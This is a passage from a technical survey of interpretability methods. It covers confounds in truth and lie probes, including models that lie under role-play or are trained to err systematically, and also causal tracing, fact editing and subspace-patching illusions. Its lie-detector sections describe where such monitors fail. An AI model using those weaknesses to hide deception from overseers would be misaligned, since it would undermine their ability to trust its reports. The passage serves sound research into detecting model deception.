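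One possible explanation is that the probe largely ignored the negation and measured whether the other words belonged together. That property agrees with truth on plain statements and is the opposite of truth on negated ones, just as the prescribed answer for a rival is the opposite of the truth. Jayabahu draws the same parallel with a 2024 study by Bürger and colleagues, which found that a direction learned from plain statements mixed truth with a second component that depended on negation. The study also found that adding negated statements separated the two.

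Negated statements are easy to write, but other properties that could explain the labels are harder to exclude than those that negation tests. Levinstein and Herrmann list several that would have matched their labels completely or almost completely, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "believed by person X". To exclude the first, a researcher needs statements that they know are true but that few people believe. Some alternatives will always remain, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they can judge. Every training label records the researcher's judgement, so a probe that predicted this judgement would fit the data perfectly, even where the researcher was wrong.

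### Searching for truth without labels

*Contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, avoids human labels during training. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced it and found that it often worked with very little data. The method pairs each question with two answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

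(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second penalises a probe for giving both versions a probability of 0.5.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can meet these conditions without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal, a probe can give p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. Both terms are then zero for every question, which is the best possible result. The proof shows only that such a probe exists; a linear probe might be unable to express it, or training might not find it.

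Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They ended each prompt about a film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50 per cent accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment. The other two methods separated the prompts by the added word instead, and so did CCS in many runs. When the prompts included a character called Alice, who gave a random opinion of each review, all three methods found her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most prominent.

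Even "Alice's opinion" is an uncertain description of what the methods found. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could instead have detected whether the word she used, "positive" or "negative", matched the word at the end of the prompt. In their prompts, both explanations always predict the same result.

### When truthful examples are enough

A probe may still measure the truth even if another label agrees with it on every training example. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's output matched the correct answer, and tested them on Bob's.

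In the middle layers, the probes usually still gave the correct answer. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In later layers, the probes sometimes matched the model's output instead. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes showed a similar pattern, which is some evidence that middle layers are the safer choice. But a researcher who has only truthful examples cannot check whether the pattern holds for a new model.

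### Lie probes and role-play

Many lie probes learn from prompts that tell a model to be either honest or deceptive. The label records the instruction, while the researcher wants to detect the lie. If the two instructions are equally common, and the deceptive one always calls for a lie, Jayabahu shows that instruction and lie agree at the rate

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where each d is how often the model lies under that instruction. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8 per cent of the time under one honest instruction and 68.8 per cent under the deceptive one, which gives about 0.785. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, which gives 1. The more obedient the model, the less its answers can show whether a probe detects lying or the instruction to lie.

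In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, each true reply followed an ordinary assistant prompt and each false reply followed a character prompt, so the prompt alone predicted the label perfectly. The researchers then placed both replies after the same character prompt.

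The paper also includes a test in which truth conflicts with obedience. For example, the model is asked to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
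| Facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Such statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fell below chance when the prompt no longer revealed the label. The next two still worked after that change, but they ranked wrong answers that followed an instruction above right answers that broke it. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe and added training examples in which the true answer breaks an instruction, so its perfect score in the final column is unsurprising. Its success with the character prompts is better evidence because its training data contained no such characters.

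Passing these tests does not exclude every other confound. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two others almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 when both replies followed the same character prompt. That score also depends on what counts as a lie in role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues compare each reply with what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so a probe that accurately tracked the character's beliefs would fail.

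### Lies and honest answers in the same words

A lie and an honest answer can have exactly the same wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines replies in which a model denies knowing something, truthfully or not. In one dataset for Llama 3.3 70B, checking whether a reply denied knowledge separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916, without using any hidden states. Among replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," directions derived from honest and deceptive role-play separated the two no better than random directions could.

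Another direction, built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, separated the identical replies in two of four models and narrowly in a third. Its training examples also used the same denials throughout, but a classifier given only the text told the two groups of questions apart 95 per cent of the time. The direction may therefore measure the kind of question as well as the model's knowledge.

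*Telling FIBS* (2026) also holds the question fixed. It first selects questions to which a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, then adds a hint towards a different answer and samples until it has one reply that keeps the original answer and one that abandons it. Because both replies follow the same prompt, a probe cannot use the question or the hint to identify which reply departs from the model's usual answer.

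## What causal tracing shows

A probe's score measures only correlation, so anything that varies with the target property can produce it. Activation patching seems to avoid this problem because the researcher sets the hidden state directly. If two runs of a model are identical except for one replaced state, the replacement must have caused any difference in their outputs.

Causal tracing rules out two confounds that affect probes. One is that the state merely accompanies the answer without affecting it, as could happen if a network encoded tense but did not use it. The other is that a classifier learned the task from its labels, which cannot happen here because patching does not involve training a classifier.

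A hidden state carries many properties, and the researcher replaces them all together, so causal tracing can't show which property produced the effect. Similarly, a randomized trial of a pill can show that the pill works, but not which ingredient is responsible. The result of causal tracing also depends on which change in the output the researcher measures, and on how the rest of the network behaves during the experiment, which may not be how it behaves normally.

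### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out where a language model recalls facts. They studied GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The method uses three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saves every hidden state. The model predicts "Seattle".
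2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but puts back one clean state, at one token and one layer, and lets the model compute the rest.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which states bring the answer back. To compare facts or models, researchers often divide the improvement by the damage:

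recovery = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted),

where each P is the probability of the correct answer. A recovery of 0 means that the restored state made no difference, and 1 means that it undid all the damage. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring a state raised it to 0.462, recovery would be 0.461 / 0.922, or 0.5.

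The ratio is unreliable when the noise lowers the probability only slightly. If the probability fell from 0.05 to 0.04, a rise of 0.01 would count as full recovery. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how an analyst's presentation affects a model's numerical estimates, caps extreme values for this reason.

Meng and colleagues used 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0 to 8.4 per cent. Restoring the single state at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

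Meng and colleagues then restored only what the MLPs or the attention modules had added at the last subject token. The MLPs' contributions raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points and attention's by 1.6. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them at the subject's last token.

Individual facts varied from this average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows". When the researchers chose the best layer separately for each fact, restoring one state at the last subject token raised the average probability to 19.5 per cent, about 11 points above the corrupted run. Choosing the highest value for each fact would inflate this average somewhat, even if the best layer were always the same.

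### Noise or a different subject

A model never encounters noisy embeddings in ordinary use, so it may work differently in the corrupted run than in a normal one. Meng and colleagues found much the same pattern with several kinds of noise, but a problem common to all of them would not show up in that comparison.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with replacing the subject, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". They used 145 pairs of prompts on GPT-2 XL and restored the MLPs' outputs at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out when the subject was replaced. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

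To see what noise does inside a model, they used a task in which the smaller GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads normally copy the right name to the output, and these heads gave "Mary" an average attention of 0.58. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads attended to "John" instead, which was now the right name. When they added noise to the second "John", the heads divided their attention between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

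The heads may have divided their attention because the noise had removed the information about which name to choose, not because they had stopped working properly. A second result is harder to explain this way. Restoring the earlier heads that largely control the name-copying heads brought recovery to 1.04 after a replacement but only 0.49 after noise, so something else in the noisy run was evidently interfering.

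Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that results obtained with noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. A lower peak with replacement does not prove that the peak with noise was an artefact, because the two methods remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum removes only what differs between them, while noise also hides what they share, such as being a famous European landmark. A state that carried only those shared facts could help after noise but not after a replacement.

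Researchers can also check whether their interventions produce unusual states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared altered states in Google's Gemma 3 with the natural variation between prompts. The interventions moved the states about equally far at the position of interest and at the next one, but had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, unless the model is more easily disrupted at the position it relies on.

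### The choice of measure

The same experiment can give different results depending on whether effects are measured in probability or logit difference. Suppose that only two answers are possible, and that the logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus the other's. If the difference rises from −6 to −3, the correct answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 4.7 per cent. If it rises from −1.5 to 1.5, also an increase of 3, the probability rises from 18 to 82 per cent.

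Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token, then divided that sum by the sum for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens had the larger total effect. The special role of the last token therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it.

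Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. When a corruption has reduced the answer's probability to 0.03, no component can lower it by more than 0.03. In the task with the names, Zhang and Nanda missed one such head when they replaced names and measured probability, but found it when they measured logit difference. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses logit differences and ordinary changes of wording, such as "apple" to "ada" in a question about the number of a's. Its recovery scores, which can be negative, revealed late components that suppress the correct count.

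The measured effect also depends on how many layers are restored together. Meng and colleagues got their 6.6 points for MLPs by restoring ten layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP had almost no effect. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring three, five or ten MLPs together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. The layers may jointly perform a step that none of them can perform alone, or restoring them together may keep corrupted information from entering between them. Either way, researchers cannot attribute the result to the layer in the middle of the group.

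### What a restored state carries

If the subject is a single token, restoring its embedding removes all the noise, so recovery is exactly 1. But the embedding may only identify the name, with later layers supplying the answer. High recovery therefore shows that the rest of the network can produce the answer from the restored state, not that the state already contains it.

Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at the last subject token but held the MLPs there to their outputs from the corrupted run. Restoring states from the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring states from higher layers kept most of its effect. This suggests that the MLPs between those layers add something needed for the answer. However, the frozen MLPs were still adding outputs computed from a noisy subject, and interference from those outputs may have caused some of the loss.

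A component can also matter because it passes on or amplifies what earlier components computed. To look for the source, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (*Weight Patching*, 2026) transfer weights instead of hidden states. They take a base model and a version of it trained further to follow instructions, and copy one component's weights from the trained version into the base model. Keeping the input the same, they measure how far this restores an internal direction associated with following instructions. The likely sources were in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers mainly gathered and routed signals from them. Because the method relies on differences between the two models, it cannot locate a fact that both store in the same way.

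### Components that look idle

Researchers often test whether a model uses a component by removing it, but the effect can be small even when the model does use it, because later layers can make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported this compensation in *The Hydra Effect*. In a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they replaced layer 18. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less.

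In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. A researcher who removed a layer that directly added 2 to the answer's logit would therefore see the logit fall by only about 0.6.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a component x that normally equals its input u and an output

y = x + f(x, u).

Suppose that f is 0 when x = u, and u otherwise. In the normal run, x = u and supplies the whole output y. If a researcher sets x to 0, f supplies u instead and y does not change, so x appears to contribute nothing.

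Removing components one at a time can also miss backups, because they may do little until the main components are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one separated the backups from other heads with an AUROC of only 0.60. The AUROC rose to 0.94 when heads were ranked by how much their effect grew after the three main name-copying heads were removed.

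Some apparent self-repair may not involve a backup. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, even in ordinary runs. If one layer adds 2 to a logit and the next responds by subtracting 1, removing the first lowers the total by 1 instead of 2. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) likewise argues that apparent self-repair reflects opposition already present in the intact model. Whether the cause is a backup or this kind of correction, removing a layer understates what it adds, but only a backup would mean that the model had another way to produce the answer.

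Causal tracing restores states instead of removing them, so the two methods make different errors. If either of two states is enough to produce the answer, restoring one in a corrupted run recovers the answer, so tracing detects both. Removing only one has no effect. If the model needs both states, removing either destroys the answer, but restoring only one may not recover it, so a low recovery score does not show that a state is unimportant.

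### Editing a fact where tracing finds it

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by changing the model's weights. Their editing method, ROME, alters one MLP layer so that the model associates a subject with a new answer, such as the Space Needle with Paris. Edits at the last subject token worked best, and those in the middle layers generalized best to reworded prompts. They took this as confirmation that the model stores the facts there.

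They had compared averages, however. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They measured an edit's success by

(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before),

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work better at a layer where that particular fact has a high recovery score.

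At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across the nine layers tested, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success. The tracing result alone explained 1.6 per cent, and adding it to the layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent.

ROME's high success rate partly explains these figures. It averaged 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods, whose success varied more, and for measures of whether an edit carried over to reworded prompts and left related facts unchanged.

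One interpretation is that tracing fails to find where the model stores facts. Its results depend on the type of noise and the measure, which gives some support to this view, but the editing results add little. If an edit can succeed almost anywhere, it can succeed whether or not the fact is stored at that location, so in the terms used for probes, its success is not sensitive to the claim about location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reach a similar conclusion from an example in which the best possible edits at random locations changed behaviour as effectively as training the whole model.

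Hase and colleagues favor the view that tracing and editing answer different questions: where information about a fact passes during a normal computation, and where a change can override that information. To test this, they made the editing task more like tracing by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the correct answer anyway. This produced the strongest link between the two, but tracing still explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. The two questions do differ, but making the tasks more similar left most of the mismatch in place.

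A third possibility is that no single layer stores a fact. Information about a subject builds up over many layers, and a strong change at one of them may outweigh the rest. This would explain why Meng and colleagues had to restore ten MLPs at a time. They had suggested that any middle layer could store any fact, in which case we should expect success at many layers. As Hase and colleagues put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

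The evidence shows that researchers should not use tracing to choose a layer for editing, or successful editing to confirm a location found by tracing. It does not settle how far facts are stored locally. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one, and found the same early-to-middle MLP site at the last subject token. The best layers for editing overlapped with that site but did not match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying edits directly.

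### Choosing a site on one set of facts and testing it on another

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied models in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. They added noise to the subject, then restored outputs at the last token of the prompt. They chose the layer using 128 facts and measured its effect on 128 others, to avoid reporting a layer that did well by luck.

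The table gives the results on the second set of facts. Each effect is the change, in logits, in the true answer's lead over a false one.

| Model | Chosen layer | Effect of restoring the layer | Effect of restoring the chosen expert | Expert's advantage over other active experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44 | 0.901 | 0.463 | 0.400 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 19 | 0.457 | 0.099 | −0.175 |

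In Qwen3, the chosen expert accounted for about half of the layer's effect. In Mixtral, the chosen expert had a positive effect but did worse than the layer's other active experts. The pair of experts that Mixtral used did better than other pairs, so the evidence supports a claim about the pair but not about a single expert. Layer 21 did slightly better than layer 19 on the new facts, so Lu and colleagues describe the site as part of a broader band of layers.

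Testing on new facts guards against a lucky choice of layer or expert, but not against problems with the noise or the measure, which affect both sets of facts. For Qwen3, the researchers therefore added a control in which they restored the expert's contribution from a different fact. The true answer's lead then changed by −0.032 instead of rising by 0.463, so not just any clean contribution would produce the improvement. But a different fact usually has a different subject as well as a different answer, so the control does not show whether the expert supplied the answer itself or information about the subject that later layers used to find it.

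## Interventions that create the effect they measure

To find out which property of a hidden state produced an effect, researchers often replace only part of the state. In subspace patching, they choose a direction v of length 1 and change only how far the state extends along it:

h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v.

If the direction v carries a single property, such as whether the subject is plural, patching along v should change only that property. A common way to find v is distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the patched model gives the outputs the researcher's hypothesis predicts. But a direction chosen for its effect may produce that effect through a mechanism the model never uses on ordinary inputs.

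### A network with three hidden units

Suppose a network turns a number x into the hidden state h = (x, x, 0) and outputs y = h₁ + h₃. The output always equals x and comes entirely from the first unit. The second unit also copies x but has no effect on the output. The third unit could affect the output, but it is zero for every input.

We now patch from x = 1 into x = 0 along v = (0, 1, 1)/√2. The source state (1, 1, 0) has a component of 1/√2 along v and the original state (0, 0, 0) has none, so the patch adds (1/√2)v = (0, ½, ½). The output rises from 0 to ½, even though the patch does not change the only unit the network uses.

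Patching either the second or the third unit alone would have no effect, because the output does not depend on the second unit, and the third is zero in both runs. Patching along the combined direction v changes the output because the second unit distinguishes the two inputs and the third can affect it. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that v carries half of the signal.

### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

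Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction like the second unit causally disconnected and one like the third dormant. They looked for combinations of the two in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts, like Zhang and Nanda's, introduce two people, repeat the name of the one who gives something, and leave the model to supply the other name. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes very little.

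Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in that MLP's 3,072 hidden units and one in the residual stream just after the layer. The MLP's output has only 768 entries, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the wrong name leads on average.

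| What they replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole state | −8 | 123.6 |

(No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so there they removed the part that the three main name-copying heads do not read.)

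Patching one direction in the MLP nearly halved the lead, but replacing everything in the MLP slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect also depended on its disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing the whole state there had a similar effect.

When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. Such a patch can therefore succeed even if the MLP has learned nothing about names.

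They expect the same problem wherever one component writes a feature to the residual stream and a later one reads it. Any MLP in between receives the feature as input, so some disconnected direction in its hidden units will probably vary with the feature. Another direction in the hidden units can write to the part of the residual stream that the later component reads. DAS can then combine the two directions.

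They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, where a patch could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that a closely related intervention has nearly the same effect as a ROME edit across a wide range of layers. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not found them.

### The dispute over calling it an illusion

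Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, respond in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions will be common, but call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". Ordinary inputs make a network's states vary in many directions, some of which are disconnected, meaning that the next layer ignores them. A direction that faithfully describes this variation will therefore usually have a disconnected part, which is not a sign of error.

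The three-unit example shows how strong this position is. Patching along (0, 1, 1)/√2 raises the output by ½, and patching along (0, 1, −1)/√2 lowers it by ½. One could therefore say that the second and third units contain two representations of x whose effects cancel, and that the patch reveals one of them. The arithmetic does not favour the alternative description, in which one unit is disconnected and the other is dormant.

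Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. Their example is Makelov and colleagues' own small network, which has the hidden state (x, 0, x) and the output 2h₂ + h₃, so the third unit carries the signal. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing the disconnected part of that unit's direction leaves only 20 per cent of its effect.

That figure depends on the length of the remaining direction. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction to about 0.45, and a patch's effect shrinks with the square of the length. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code restores the length to 1 and expect this to make the loss worse. In fact, the rescaled direction has the full effect. But the illusory direction also has the full effect after the same treatment, so the test cannot distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network.

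Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from real models. The MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, against 74.8 per cent for the residual direction, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. They note that a lead in logits can halve while the probability of the correct name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the GPT-2 experiment, however, the average lead was about 3.5, which gives odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. Reducing that lead by 46.7 per cent would lower the odds to about 6.5 to 1, a substantial change even though the correct name stays ahead.

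Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may do no more than produce one particular answer. In the experiment on names, they tested the directions on new names and sentence templates.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definition of a true explanation, and that two real representations could cancel each other out. They consider such cancellation unlikely because the effect does not require trained MLP weights, and because it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components took part in the task.

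Both sides can accept that patching along the direction changes the output. They can also agree that GPT-2 does not work out the order of the names in the MLP, since Wu and colleagues found in their own measurements that this step happens mainly in the attention module of layer 8. A successful patch is not enough to show that the MLP helps produce the answer on ordinary prompts, and the result of replacing the whole MLP is evidence against that claim.

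### States that the model never produces

A patched state combines parts of two runs, so it may be unlike any state the model produces by itself. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping coordinates in every possible way will produce such states unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with the axes. They also found divergent states in practice with DAS, sparse autoencoders and patches that add the average difference between two classes.

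They call divergence harmless when later computations ignore it, and pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of their examples, a network assigns a state to class A if any of three units is active. One of these units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The states in class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those in class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is zero for all four. Adding the average difference between the classes, (½, ½, 0, −½), to the first class-B state gives (½, ½, 1, −½). This raises the unit's value to ½, and the network answers A solely because of this unit, which never contributes to that answer on natural inputs. Adding the same difference to the other class-B state also produces A, but through a unit that class A normally uses. The output alone does not distinguish these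 cases.

Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A change that the next layer's matrix cancels out is harmless to a claim about that layer's output, but it could mislead someone studying the contributions of individual units. A patch can also seem harmless on the prompts a researcher tests but change the model's behaviour on others.

Grant and colleagues propose keeping patched states closer to natural ones during the search for a direction. If a patch should produce a state in which one variable has the value u and another has the value w, they average natural states with those values to get a target h*. They then add a penalty to the training objective:

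½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½cos(h′, h*),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two states. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance does not guarantee that no hidden pathway is active, and they leave open how to recognise harmful divergence.

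### Detecting hidden pathways that researchers planted

In a real model, nobody knows which patches succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, dealt with this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each pathway unit had a threshold slightly above the highest value its input reached on any benchmark prompt, so it stayed inactive on those prompts unless an intervention pushed its input past the threshold. A patch that gave the expected answer only with the pathways on had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

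The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject and choosing "he" or "she" to refer to a person. Liu and Chen tested whether various measurements could identify which successes depended on a planted pathway, using 1,405,500 interventions. On the pronoun task, the distance from the patched state to the nearest natural state had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, so patches that worked by the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes. A remedy that only keeps patched states close to natural ones might therefore miss these patches, although Liu and Chen did not test Grant and colleagues' penalty.

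A test later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen reran the patched model while keeping each later MLP unit within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that made individual units unusually active.

The test's design partly guarantees this success, because the test disables the kind of activity that defines those pathways. A harder version spread the signal over 128 existing units and kept each within its normal range, so only their combination was unusual. The AUROC then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant of the test that compared whole patterns of activity reached 0.73 to 0.85 in most of those settings, but only 0.48 on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

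Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that contained the pathways. The table gives the percentage of DAS's successes in which a planted pathway supplied more than half of the answer's lead. Each range covers the three types of pathway that make individual units unusually active.

| Model | Pronouns | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 0.2–7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 |
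| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 |

DAS often selected a planted pathway instead of the model's own mechanism. Patching through that pathway changed the answer, so reporting how often the answer changes, as Wu and colleagues recommend, would not reveal the problem. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced the share of successful pronoun patches that relied on planted pathways from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. When Liu and Chen also prevented DAS from using the genuine direction, some patches still succeeded despite the penalty, and at least 92 per cent of those relied on a planted pathway.

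Liu and Chen deliberately made the planted pathways easy to exploit, so these percentages do not indicate how common the problem is. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes with standard interventions depended on unusual activity in individual units. The main exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of this version's 154 successes on subject–verb agreement appeared to depend on such activity, but without planted pathways Liu and Chen could not confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

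They also checked how much this survey could have missed. The same measurement detected 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes when a planted pathway made individual units unusually active, but at most 2.6 per cent when every unit stayed within its usual range. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence only against pathways that make individual units unusually active.

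### Directions with more effect than the whole state

Patching along a learned direction can also change the output more than replacing the entire state does. In the three-unit network, replacing the whole state at x = 0 with the state at x = 1 raises the output by 1. Patching along (2, 1, 1)/√6 adds (1, ½, ½) to the state and raises the output by 1.5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why this happens. To a first approximation, if a researcher divides the change in a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can exceed the whole only if the remainder pushes the output back. In the example, the remainder is (0, ½, −½), which lowers the output by ½. For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect that any direction can have is

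½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖),

where Δ is the difference between the two states and w records how strongly the output responds to each entry. Here Δ = (1, 1, 0) and w = (1, 0, 1), so the maximum is ½(1 + 2) = 1.5. The best direction lies halfway between Δ and w, and it exceeds the whole because it moves the third unit, which the input never changes.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the intended answer and so favours directions like this one. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS in 1,168 combinations of task and model, across fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. They patched the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state has the same effect as replacing the input. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 combinations, and its median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large. When they started from the same initial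 directions but trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, its effect differed from that target by a median of 3 per cent.

In six of the smaller models, replacing the subspace found by DAS had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 4,300 of them, DAS changed the output even though replacing the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the input. Training DAS to match the whole state's effect at each location removed most of the excess, which suggests that the original training objective largely caused it.

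This matters when comparing methods. The CausalGym benchmark ranks methods by how strongly their patches change the output, and the median score of DAS is two to three times that of replacing the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of replacing the whole state beside the effect of every learned patch. If the learned patch has a larger effect, the excess by itself is not evidence about the model. If replacing the whole state has no effect, an effect from the learned patch does not show that the model uses that location.

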